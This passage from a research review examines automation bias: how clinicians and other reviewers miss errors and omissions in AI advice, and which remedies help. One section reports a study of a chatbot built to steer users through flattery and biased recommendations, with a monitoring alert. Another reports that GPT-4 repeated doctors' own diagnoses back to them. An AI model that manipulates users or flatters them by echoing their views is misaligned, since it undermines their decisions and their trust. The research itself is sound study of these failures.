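Without advice, neither group was more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men, but both were when given biased instructions. With those instructions, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men among clinicians, and 1.55 times as high among non-experts. Biased descriptions produced no clear disparity in either group.

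Clinical experience gave little protection against biased instructions. Measured in log odds, the clinicians' response to biased instructions was 0.77 times that of the non-experts, and their response to unbiased instructions was 0.96 times. Both figures are compatible with no difference between the groups. The wording of the advice mattered much more than clinical experience. If half the clinicians would otherwise have called the police, a biased instruction to do so would raise the share to 74%, while a biased flag would leave it at about 47%.

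The description probably didn't help clinicians recognise the bias, because it also weakened their response to the unbiased model. The two versions also differed in content. When the model didn't recommend the police, people in the instruction groups read a recommendation to send medical help, while people in the description groups saw no flag. The instructions therefore drew a sharper contrast between the two kinds of call. The use of GPT-2, which is long out of date, matters little here because participants saw only one line of advice.

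### A single diagnosis, a ranked list or the reasoning

Longer advice gives a writer more choices about layout. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and typed in their own diagnoses. Some worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats:

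| Format | GPT-4's answer was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Radiologists gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (top answer) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Only the gain from the reasoning format was statistically reliable.

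Asking GPT-4 for a different format changed its answers as well as their presentation, so the comparison doesn't establish that a ranked list makes experts less likely to notice errors or that reasoning makes them more likely to. GPT-4's top answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning therefore had better advice, and each group saw wrong answers to a different set of cases. The additional errors in the lists may have been more plausible and so harder to catch.

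Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this problem by keeping only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 96% of the time with the list, 94% with the reasoning, 90% with the single diagnosis and 78% on their own, and the reasoning format no longer had a significant benefit. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases. GPT-4 was probably right in all of them, because radiologists often repeated the list's wrong answers and could hardly have reached 96% if it had been wrong in any. The restricted comparison therefore mostly measures how people use correct advice. Another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, favoured the reasoning format over both others. But with 20 cases, no adjustment can fully separate the effect of the format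 from the difficulty of the cases.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities, as people did with the fault trees. This can explain at most four of the seven cases in which the top answer was wrong. In the other three, the right diagnosis was lower on the list and radiologists who gave the top answer had passed over it, so an order effect seems more likely. A clinic administrator reading five ranked options might also pass over a better one lower on the list.

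Experts who reject a wrong answer do not always find the right one. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning rejected its answer in about 2.8 of the four cases where it was wrong, and in between 1 and 1.5 of the 16 cases where it was right. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists, so at most about half of the justified rejections can have led to the right diagnosis.

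Experts reject good advice in other settings too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that in about three-quarters of studies, people overruled algorithms even after learning that the algorithms were more accurate. This tendency was strongest among highly trained experts. Experts seem to have trouble judging when to trust the machine, since they trust it too much in some cases and too little in others.

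### Mistakes that experts would have made anyway

An expert and a model can give the same wrong answer by coincidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only about half of the consultations, chosen at random.

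When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. More than two-thirds of the matches would therefore have happened anyway. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, in which the same symptom is likely to mislead both a doctor and a model. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance, because the experiment was small. Most studies of automation bias don't measure how often experts make the same error without seeing the advice, so their figures for how often experts "follow" wrong advice are probably too high.

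Even so, bad advice seems to make experts perform worse than they would alone. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals fell significantly below its unaided level when the AI's recommendation was wrong. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports the same effect when clinicians chose antidepressants. That choice is closer to a plan than a diagnosis is, because it concerns what to do next.

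When experts miss errors in AI advice, the fact that it came from an AI may not be the main reason. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was presented as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary habit of trusting a colleague's advice.

### Wrong suggestions and years of experience

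Experience reduces the effect of wrong suggestions, but the size of the reduction varies widely between studies. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

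| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Radiologists were less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, and this drop was about 0.6 times as large for the most experienced as for the least experienced. Even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. But the radiologists never rated these images without a suggestion, so the drop combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Sánchez adds that nothing was at stake and that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. But rarer errors might be harder to catch, because people have less reason to stay alert.

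Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found no such effect on specialists. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan with and without a commercial AI program, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless as an aneurysm. Trainees were certain that there was no aneurysm in 63% of their readings of these spots without the program, and in 23% with it. Among qualified radiologists the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and among specialists in brain imaging it was 63% both times.

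That gives an expert ratio of zero, though with only three readers at each level, the true figure could easily be higher. The result may differ from the mammogram result partly because the program marked a particular spot on an artery, which a specialist could inspect. To check a rating of a whole mammogram, a reader has to judge the image again from scratch. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI helps doctors more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, but nobody has tested it directly.

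If this is right, an administrator would be more likely to catch a wrong statement about a named clinic, which takes one phone call to check, than a wrong claim that the weekend switch is "low risk". People who catch an error may still not act on it. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up an alarm they doubted, in case of legal trouble.

### Physicians trained to question AI

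Doctors who know that language models make mistakes can still be misled by those mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025, each physician worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half were offered unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

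Physicians scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points. They put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages understate what one bad recommendation can do, because half of the cases in the flawed set contained no planted error. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model. If the whole 18.3-point drop came from cases in which a physician read a planted error, the drop in those cases was

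18.3 / (0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 52 points.

This estimate is rough because physicians who consulted the model may not have done so for every case. It falls within the range of drops that Dratsch and colleagues found for mammograms. As in that experiment, it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show whether the course helped. The drop might have been larger without it.

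### Drafts that doctors could edit

Reviewing a plan is more like editing a draft than choosing a diagnosis, because the reviewer has to decide whether the whole text is fit to use. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages, four of which had serious faults. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty replies on average. Only one physician dealt with all four.

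Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty reply unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. At least 65% missed each fault, so at least a fifth edited each faulty reply but left the fault in. A reviewer's edits are therefore poor evidence that the errors are gone. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

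Doctors in Seoul did much better at catching a procedure that a model had invented. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and then, after an hour's break, edit the model's drafts for the same cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed the error, and the least experienced one left it in.

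One of the six reviewers (17%) let the error through, but with a single error and so few reviewers, the true rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to over 60%. The task was also easier than the one Biro's physicians faced, because these physicians had written about the same patient earlier in the session, and anyone who remembered the case could see that the splint didn't belong. An administrator reading about twenty clinics they have never visited has no such memory to rely on, so their position is closer to that of Biro's physicians.

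Many heart-monitoring machines use older software to print a suggested diagnosis, and they sometimes wrongly report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real practice in which clinicians accepted this wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs. The clinicians had the heart trace in front of them and could check the diagnosis against it.

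### Everyday use

Clinicians seem more sceptical of AI drafts at work than in Biro's experiment. Patricia Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians whose message software offered AI-written replies. Physician's Weekly reports that the clinicians used only 20% of the drafts on average. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that few clinicians in several live trials adopted the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed changes. In one of those trials, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but rewrote much of the substance, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*.

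Discarding AI-drafted replies could greatly reduce the number of errors that reach patients. If clinicians discard 80% of drafts regardless of quality and miss two-thirds of the faults in the rest, about 13% of faulty drafts get through (0.2 × 0.67). The figure would be lower if clinicians mostly discard faulty drafts. It would be higher if they mostly discard drafts for being long-winded, or if reading a draft that overlooks a danger leads them to overlook it in their own reply.

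None of these trials planted errors, so they measured how often clinicians changed the drafts but not how many faults remained. Correcting a draft may also take longer than writing a reply from scratch, according to an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Doctors can respond by ignoring the drafts, as many in the trials did, or by checking them less carefully.

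The low rate of use in the message trials is probably a poor guide to how often people reject a full plan. A doctor can write a short reply to a patient in a minute or two, but an administrator would need days to write a migration plan. A manager who has asked for a plan is therefore less likely to discard it than a doctor is to discard a drafted reply.

### Little evidence from other professions

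Studies that count how many known errors lawyers, policy officials or engineers catch in AI-written text are hard to find. In software, the closest test is Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, but its paid testers were not reviewing a plan. The hotline experiment is probably the closest to a policy decision, because clinicians had to follow a rule about when to involve the police as well as use their medical knowledge.

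Sánchez cites an opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which the use of AI may have been a factor. Such claims could eventually show what kinds of error professionals miss, but not how often they miss them, because claims include only the errors that somebody noticed afterwards and thought worth pursuing. A risk missing from a plan may never lead to a claim, since the people harmed may not know that anyone should have warned them.

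### Missing warnings

Biro's experiment is one of the few that included both errors and omissions. Two of the four faulty replies contained errors, one a misspelt drug name and the other out-of-date advice on Covid vaccination. The other two did not address an emergency. One did not mention signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the danger to the child.

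The physicians missed each of the four faults at least 65% of the time, and about two-thirds of the time on average, so their miss rates for wrong statements and omissions could not have differed much. But the experiment had only two faults of each kind. The missing warnings were also unusually easy to notice, because the patient's message listed the symptoms and physicians learn to recognise them. The reply about stomach viruses also gave a wrong explanation that a physician could have questioned.

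When an AI fails to mark a problem, experts can be less likely to notice it than if they had worked without AI. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without an AI marking suspected cancers. The readers found 39% of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, compared with 71% of the same cancers when they worked without it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, it is the clearest evidence that experts treat the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing is wrong.

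Song and colleagues found six drafts with an omission among the discharge notes from Seoul and looked for the same item in the physicians' own hand-written notes. Of the 36 hand-written notes, 21 also left it out, which suggests that many of the omissions were minor. The other 15 included it, so those physicians had thought it worth recording an hour or so before they edited the draft. Checking whether they put it back would have directly measured how often doctors restore missing information, but the audit checked the edited notes only for the invented procedure.

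Independent doctors' ratings give indirect evidence of whether physicians caught omissions in the drafts. The doctors scored the drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before editing and 4.23 afterwards, while conciseness rose from 3.98 to 4.23, so the physicians seem to have removed more than they added. The fall in completeness was small, and it was no longer reliable when the researchers used only each rater's first 50 sets of notes, but there is no sign that editing made the notes more complete. The hand-written notes scored only 4.03 for completeness, so a draft with gaps could still be more complete than what a busy doctor writes alone.

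Doctors notice some omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback 147 times on AI summaries of patients' records, and they reported missing information more often than invented information. We can't calculate from this feedback what share of omissions the physicians missed, because it covers only the ones they noticed. Summaries written by people also leave things out. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians preferred the AI-written summary to the human-written one in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI hadn't omitted important information.

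People who each read only one document may not notice an omission that recurs across many. Sánchez gives the example of a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians who used it every day couldn't tell, because they saw one patient at a time. A single administrator likewise couldn't tell if a language model regularly left data-loss risks out of migration plans.

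Relying on AI might also weaken reviewers' ability to find what it misses. Before four Polish clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors there found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After the clinics began using AI in some colonoscopies, the rate in those done without it fell to 22.4%. The study compared only the three months before the change with the three months after and had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain the fall.

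In all of these medical examples, the expert had the missing information in an image, a message or the patient's record. The clinic administrator has no such source for the missing laboratory results. The share of reviewers who miss such an omission is probably higher than the 75% who missed the danger to the child, but no published study seems to have measured it with complete plans.

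## What reduces the effect of presentation?

People can try to reduce the effect of presentation by changing the text, the procedure for reviewing it or the person who reads it. Changing the text has the best evidence, at least for wording. Making people think before they accept advice has had mixed results, and general warnings have mostly failed. Few of these remedies help when the plan leaves out a risk.

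### Complete figures, checklists and lists of risks

The simplest change is to describe each outcome in both positive and negative terms, which eliminated the framing effect in Druckman's experiment. In DeKay's experiment, giving both numbers but describing them in the same terms only reduced the effect. So a plan should say that 18 of 20 clinics reopened on time and 2 reopened late, instead of saying that 18 reopened on time and 2 "did not reopen on time". This adds a few words per figure, and anybody can easily check whether the writer has done it.

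The remedy for relative claims such as "halves late deliveries" is to give absolute numbers. But someone has to find the starting figure, and a language model that doesn't have it may invent one.

The largest body of evidence on this approach concerns patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out each treatment option with its benefits and harms, usually in absolute numbers. A 2024 Cochrane review led by Dawn Stacey covered 209 trials. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised patients' scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the share who had an accurate idea of the risks. The trials tested complete aids, so they don't show how much the numbers contributed. They also don't show whether patients became less sensitive to wording. Specialists write these aids after reviewing the research, which nobody does for a routine plan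 that a manager requests from an AI.

The best-known test of checklists is in surgery. The World Health Organization's list requires the surgical team to confirm points such as the patient's identity and allergies aloud. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the surgical death rate at eight hospitals fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the list was introduced. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, David Urbach and colleagues found a fall from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance. Both were before-and-after studies. A common explanation for the weaker result is that some teams ticked the boxes without talking through the items.

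A language model can easily comply in the same empty way, because it will write something fluent in any field on a form. If the form has a field for "main risks", the clinic's plan will list some, whether or not anyone has looked for them. A better field would be for which clinics the writer contacted about lost data and what they answered. If the entry was "none", the reader would learn that the writer had not contacted any.

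A writer who must list rejected alternatives can comply by adding a decoy, a plan that is plainly worse than the recommended one. Asking for the strongest case for the runner-up, at the same length as the case for the recommended plan, would make this harder.

Long lists of risks can also mislead. In 2017 Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar found that people judged a drug's side effects to be less severe overall when an advertisement listed minor ones along with the serious ones. People seem to average the severity of the items instead of adding it up. If the clinic manager rates losing laboratory results at 9 out of 10 for severity, and the plan also lists four nuisances that each rate 2, the average falls to 3.4. But the work of Koehler and colleagues suggests that listing more ways to fail makes failure seem more likely. A manager could therefore conclude that trouble is likely but mild,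 when the real danger is unlikely but serious. Putting the risks that could change the decision in a separate section would probably help with both problems, though nobody seems to have tested this with plans.

Adding an explanation is less promising. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. The radiologists who did better with step-by-step reasoning also had better advice, so their results are weak evidence that explanations help. An explanation may help only when it makes checking easy. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task.

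### Making people think before they accept

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people engage with a decision before they can accept a machine's answer. One version makes people commit to a judgement before the advice appears, so that the advice can't anchor it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), forcing designs reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but they mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. According to Ghosh and colleagues, people found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

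*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that the same forcing designs also made people rely less on correct advice. Suppose 20 plans in 100 are faulty, and forced reflection leads people to reject an extra 10% of the faulty plans and an extra 5% of the sound ones. They then reject two more faulty plans and four more sound ones. That is worth doing only if adopting a faulty plan does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a sound one, which is probably true for a surgical plan but probably not for a choice of meeting room.

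Forcing can also fail. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric violence risk, which is much like the crisis hotline task. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in that experiment.

Ghosh and colleagues tested exercises that made people reflect on whole plans. One group picked a step and identified the assumptions behind it. Another named the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a comparison group did neither. People who only looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was reliable only when they were compared with the what-if group, not with the comparison group. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no exercise.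 The paper recommends the assumptions exercise, but the results are too inconsistent to support that. People found the what-if exercise more helpful, so their preferences are a poor guide to what works.

Looking for assumptions in the clinic's plan still seems sensible. A manager who asks what the Friday export assumes might notice that it covers completed test results and wonder about the unfinished ones. But *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that forcing designs explain only the option the machine has chosen. With such a design, the manager thinks harder about the weekend switch but learns nothing about a plan the model didn't propose.

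### Forming a view before or after the AI's

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, first released in 2025, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the model's analysis before giving their own, while the other 43 answered first, then saw the model's analysis and could revise. In both groups, the model also wrote a comparison of its analysis with the doctor's.

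| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Doctors who judged first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, since the true difference could range from 2 points in favour of judging first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the task closest to a plan.

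This is weaker evidence against judging first than it looks. The model outscored unaided doctors, so anything that drew them towards its answers tended to help. When doctors judged first, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Judging first should matter most when the advice is wrong, but the researchers did not test this by planting wrong advice.

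The model in the trial was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it sometimes repeated doctors' own diagnoses to them when they wanted a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, and 3% of the time when it made its list first. The clinic manager can avoid this by making a judgement first but not showing it to the model until the model has written its plan.

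### A second plan or a second reviewer

A second reader helps only as far as the two readers' blind spots differ. If each misses a fault with probability m, and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

m² + r × m(1 − m).

In Biro's experiment, 15 of 20 physicians (75%) missed the danger to a child. If two reviewers with that miss rate worked independently, both would miss the danger 56% of the time. That figure rises to 66% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 75% if they always miss the same things.

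The formula also applies to two plans that might each leave out a risk. If one model writes both from the same brochure, r is probably close to 1, so the second plan should come from a different model with different sources. Nobody seems to have measured r for AI-written plans. Each extra plan also takes the manager more time to read.

There is some evidence that human reviewers improve by talking to each other. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored proposals for research projects, which are a kind of plan. Four people separately scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, one person's preference between two proposals matched that of someone in the other pair an estimated 53% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards, the figure was 68% for preferences held with strong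 confidence.

The figure measured agreement with the other pair, so two people who had merely talked each other into the same view would not have raised it. But part of the gain came from dropping the less confident preferences. Experts can also agree and be wrong, because they can share a mistake. Some of the disagreements had a simple cause, such as one person misreading a proposal, and a short conversation is an easy way to fix that.

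Language models were poor substitutes for these reviewers. Baig, Joren and Benton kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in the experts' scores. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of them, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. The small sample gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even the best model was hard to distinguish from guessing. The researchers also found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which could favour a weak plan that closely echoes the manager's request. *TASTE* did not vary how the proposals were written, so it gives no direct evidence on whether an AI reviewer resists framing.

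### Warning, teaching and advising the reader

General warnings had no effect in the best test of them, a 2026 study in *Science Advances* by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Participants wrote short essays with an AI tool that suggested phrases favouring one side of an issue. The two experiments had 2,582 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's side on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

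In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks beforehand. They warned some people in advance that the tool was biased and told others straight after they had finished. Neither reduced the shift in opinion. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, which may be why the warning failed. People who can't see the slant in a sentence don't know what to correct, or by how much. The "Sponsored" labels on books may have had little effect for a similar reason.

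Williams-Ceci wondered whether people need a warning at the moment the slanted text appears, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested almost exactly that. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten set points, for example by flattering them or praising one hotel over another. For some participants, a separate program, shown as a cartoon dog, monitored the conversation and barked when it detected steering.

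| Protection | Steered choices that went the chatbot's way |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Alert during the conversation, easy to dismiss | 53.7% |
| The same alert, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alert was reliably better than no protection. Its benefit was clearest when one hotel had a lower rating and a higher price than another. 50% of unprotected people chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible alerts. But each group had just 30 people, and the differences between the four kinds of protection could be due to chance, so it is too early to conclude that alerts work better than briefings or that compulsory replies do harm.

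The alerts may also have made people suspicious of the chatbot in general, since nearly a third of the alerts appeared where the researchers had planned no steering. In eight of the ten steered choices, resisting meant declining a suggestion, and a suggestion that comes with a compliment may still be good. Alerts probably also become less effective with repeated use, because Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people got used to repeated warnings. Something other than recognising manipulation apparently protected people, as 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

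Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to help either. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. The article also describes a 1997 experiment in which a computer praised people who knew the praise was unrelated to their performance. Compared with people who got neutral feedback, they still felt better about their performance and rated the computer as more competent.

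Teaching statistics looks more promising. Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (2020), in *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect*, gave Argentine medical students and residents a questionnaire on framing before and after a course on probability, effect size and sampling. Full answers came from 79 students, whose course lasted a semester, and 93 residents, whose course lasted two months. After the course, the students no longer showed the usual tendency to play safe with gains and gamble with losses. That tendency was weaker among residents to begin with and did not change, but they stopped responding to whether a message stressed benefits or losses.

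Among the residents, the measured effect of attribute framing (as in "90% reopened on time") grew after the course. The study had no comparison group, and people answered the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the questionnaire. The course took a semester, which is a long time for a partial improvement that nobody tested on real decisions.

A manager could instead ask a language model to point out biases as they arise. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested this with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no help, and another had to send a question to a model before answering. The table shows how much an irrelevant detail changed their answers:

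| Irrelevant detail | No model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Having already paid $300 instead of $30 for a worse meeting room | 29 points | 16 points |
| Bad luck last time on the better of two routes | 32 points | 10 points |
| A random number shown before estimating daily births in the US | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

The last result probably has little to do with resisting anchors, because a model can supply the true figure of about 9,900. In a fourth problem, about magazine subscriptions, people who used the model showed a decoy effect, while people without it did not. In BIT's own tests, the model correctly identified the decoy and then recommended the option the decoy was meant to make look better.

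Dropout may have exaggerated the benefits. Of the people without the model, 94% finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to consult it, and the people who stayed in that second group may have been more careful to start with. A version of the model that asked questions instead of giving answers did not significantly reduce the influence of money already spent. The model had improved some answers, but when BIT took it away and set similar problems on decoys and past spending, people who had used it did no better than the others.

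### Which remedies can find a missing risk?

The case for complete figures rests on large randomised experiments, but those tested a sentence or two at a time. The evidence on procedures comes from tasks closer to reading a plan, and it is thinner and less consistent. The evidence on warnings and training is the weakest, since the largest experiment found no benefit, the most encouraging one had 30 people per group and the training study had no comparison group. None of these studies measured whether people found an important fact that a complete plan had left out. For the clinic, that fact is the missing laboratory results, and the remedies' prospects of revealing it are very different:

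| Remedy | Could it reveal the missing laboratory results? |
|---|---|
| Outcomes stated both ways, absolute numbers | No, because they complete only the figures already in the plan |
| Required list of risks | Only if it names lost data and the writer has to ask the other clinics |
| Judging first, forced reflection | Only if the manager thinks of lost data unaided |
| Second plan or reviewer | Yes, if the second source knows about one of the three clinics |
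| Warnings, training | No, though they might prompt the manager to look further |

Students in Brenner's study allowed for the missing side of a dispute much better after answering one question about that side. A manager considering a change of software could build on that by listing everything that might go wrong before reading the plan, then looking for each item in the text. The plan's wording can't influence a list that already exists, and the manager would easily notice if the plan didn't mention lost data. People's own lists have gaps too, so the manager should ask someone at a clinic that has already switched to add to the list.
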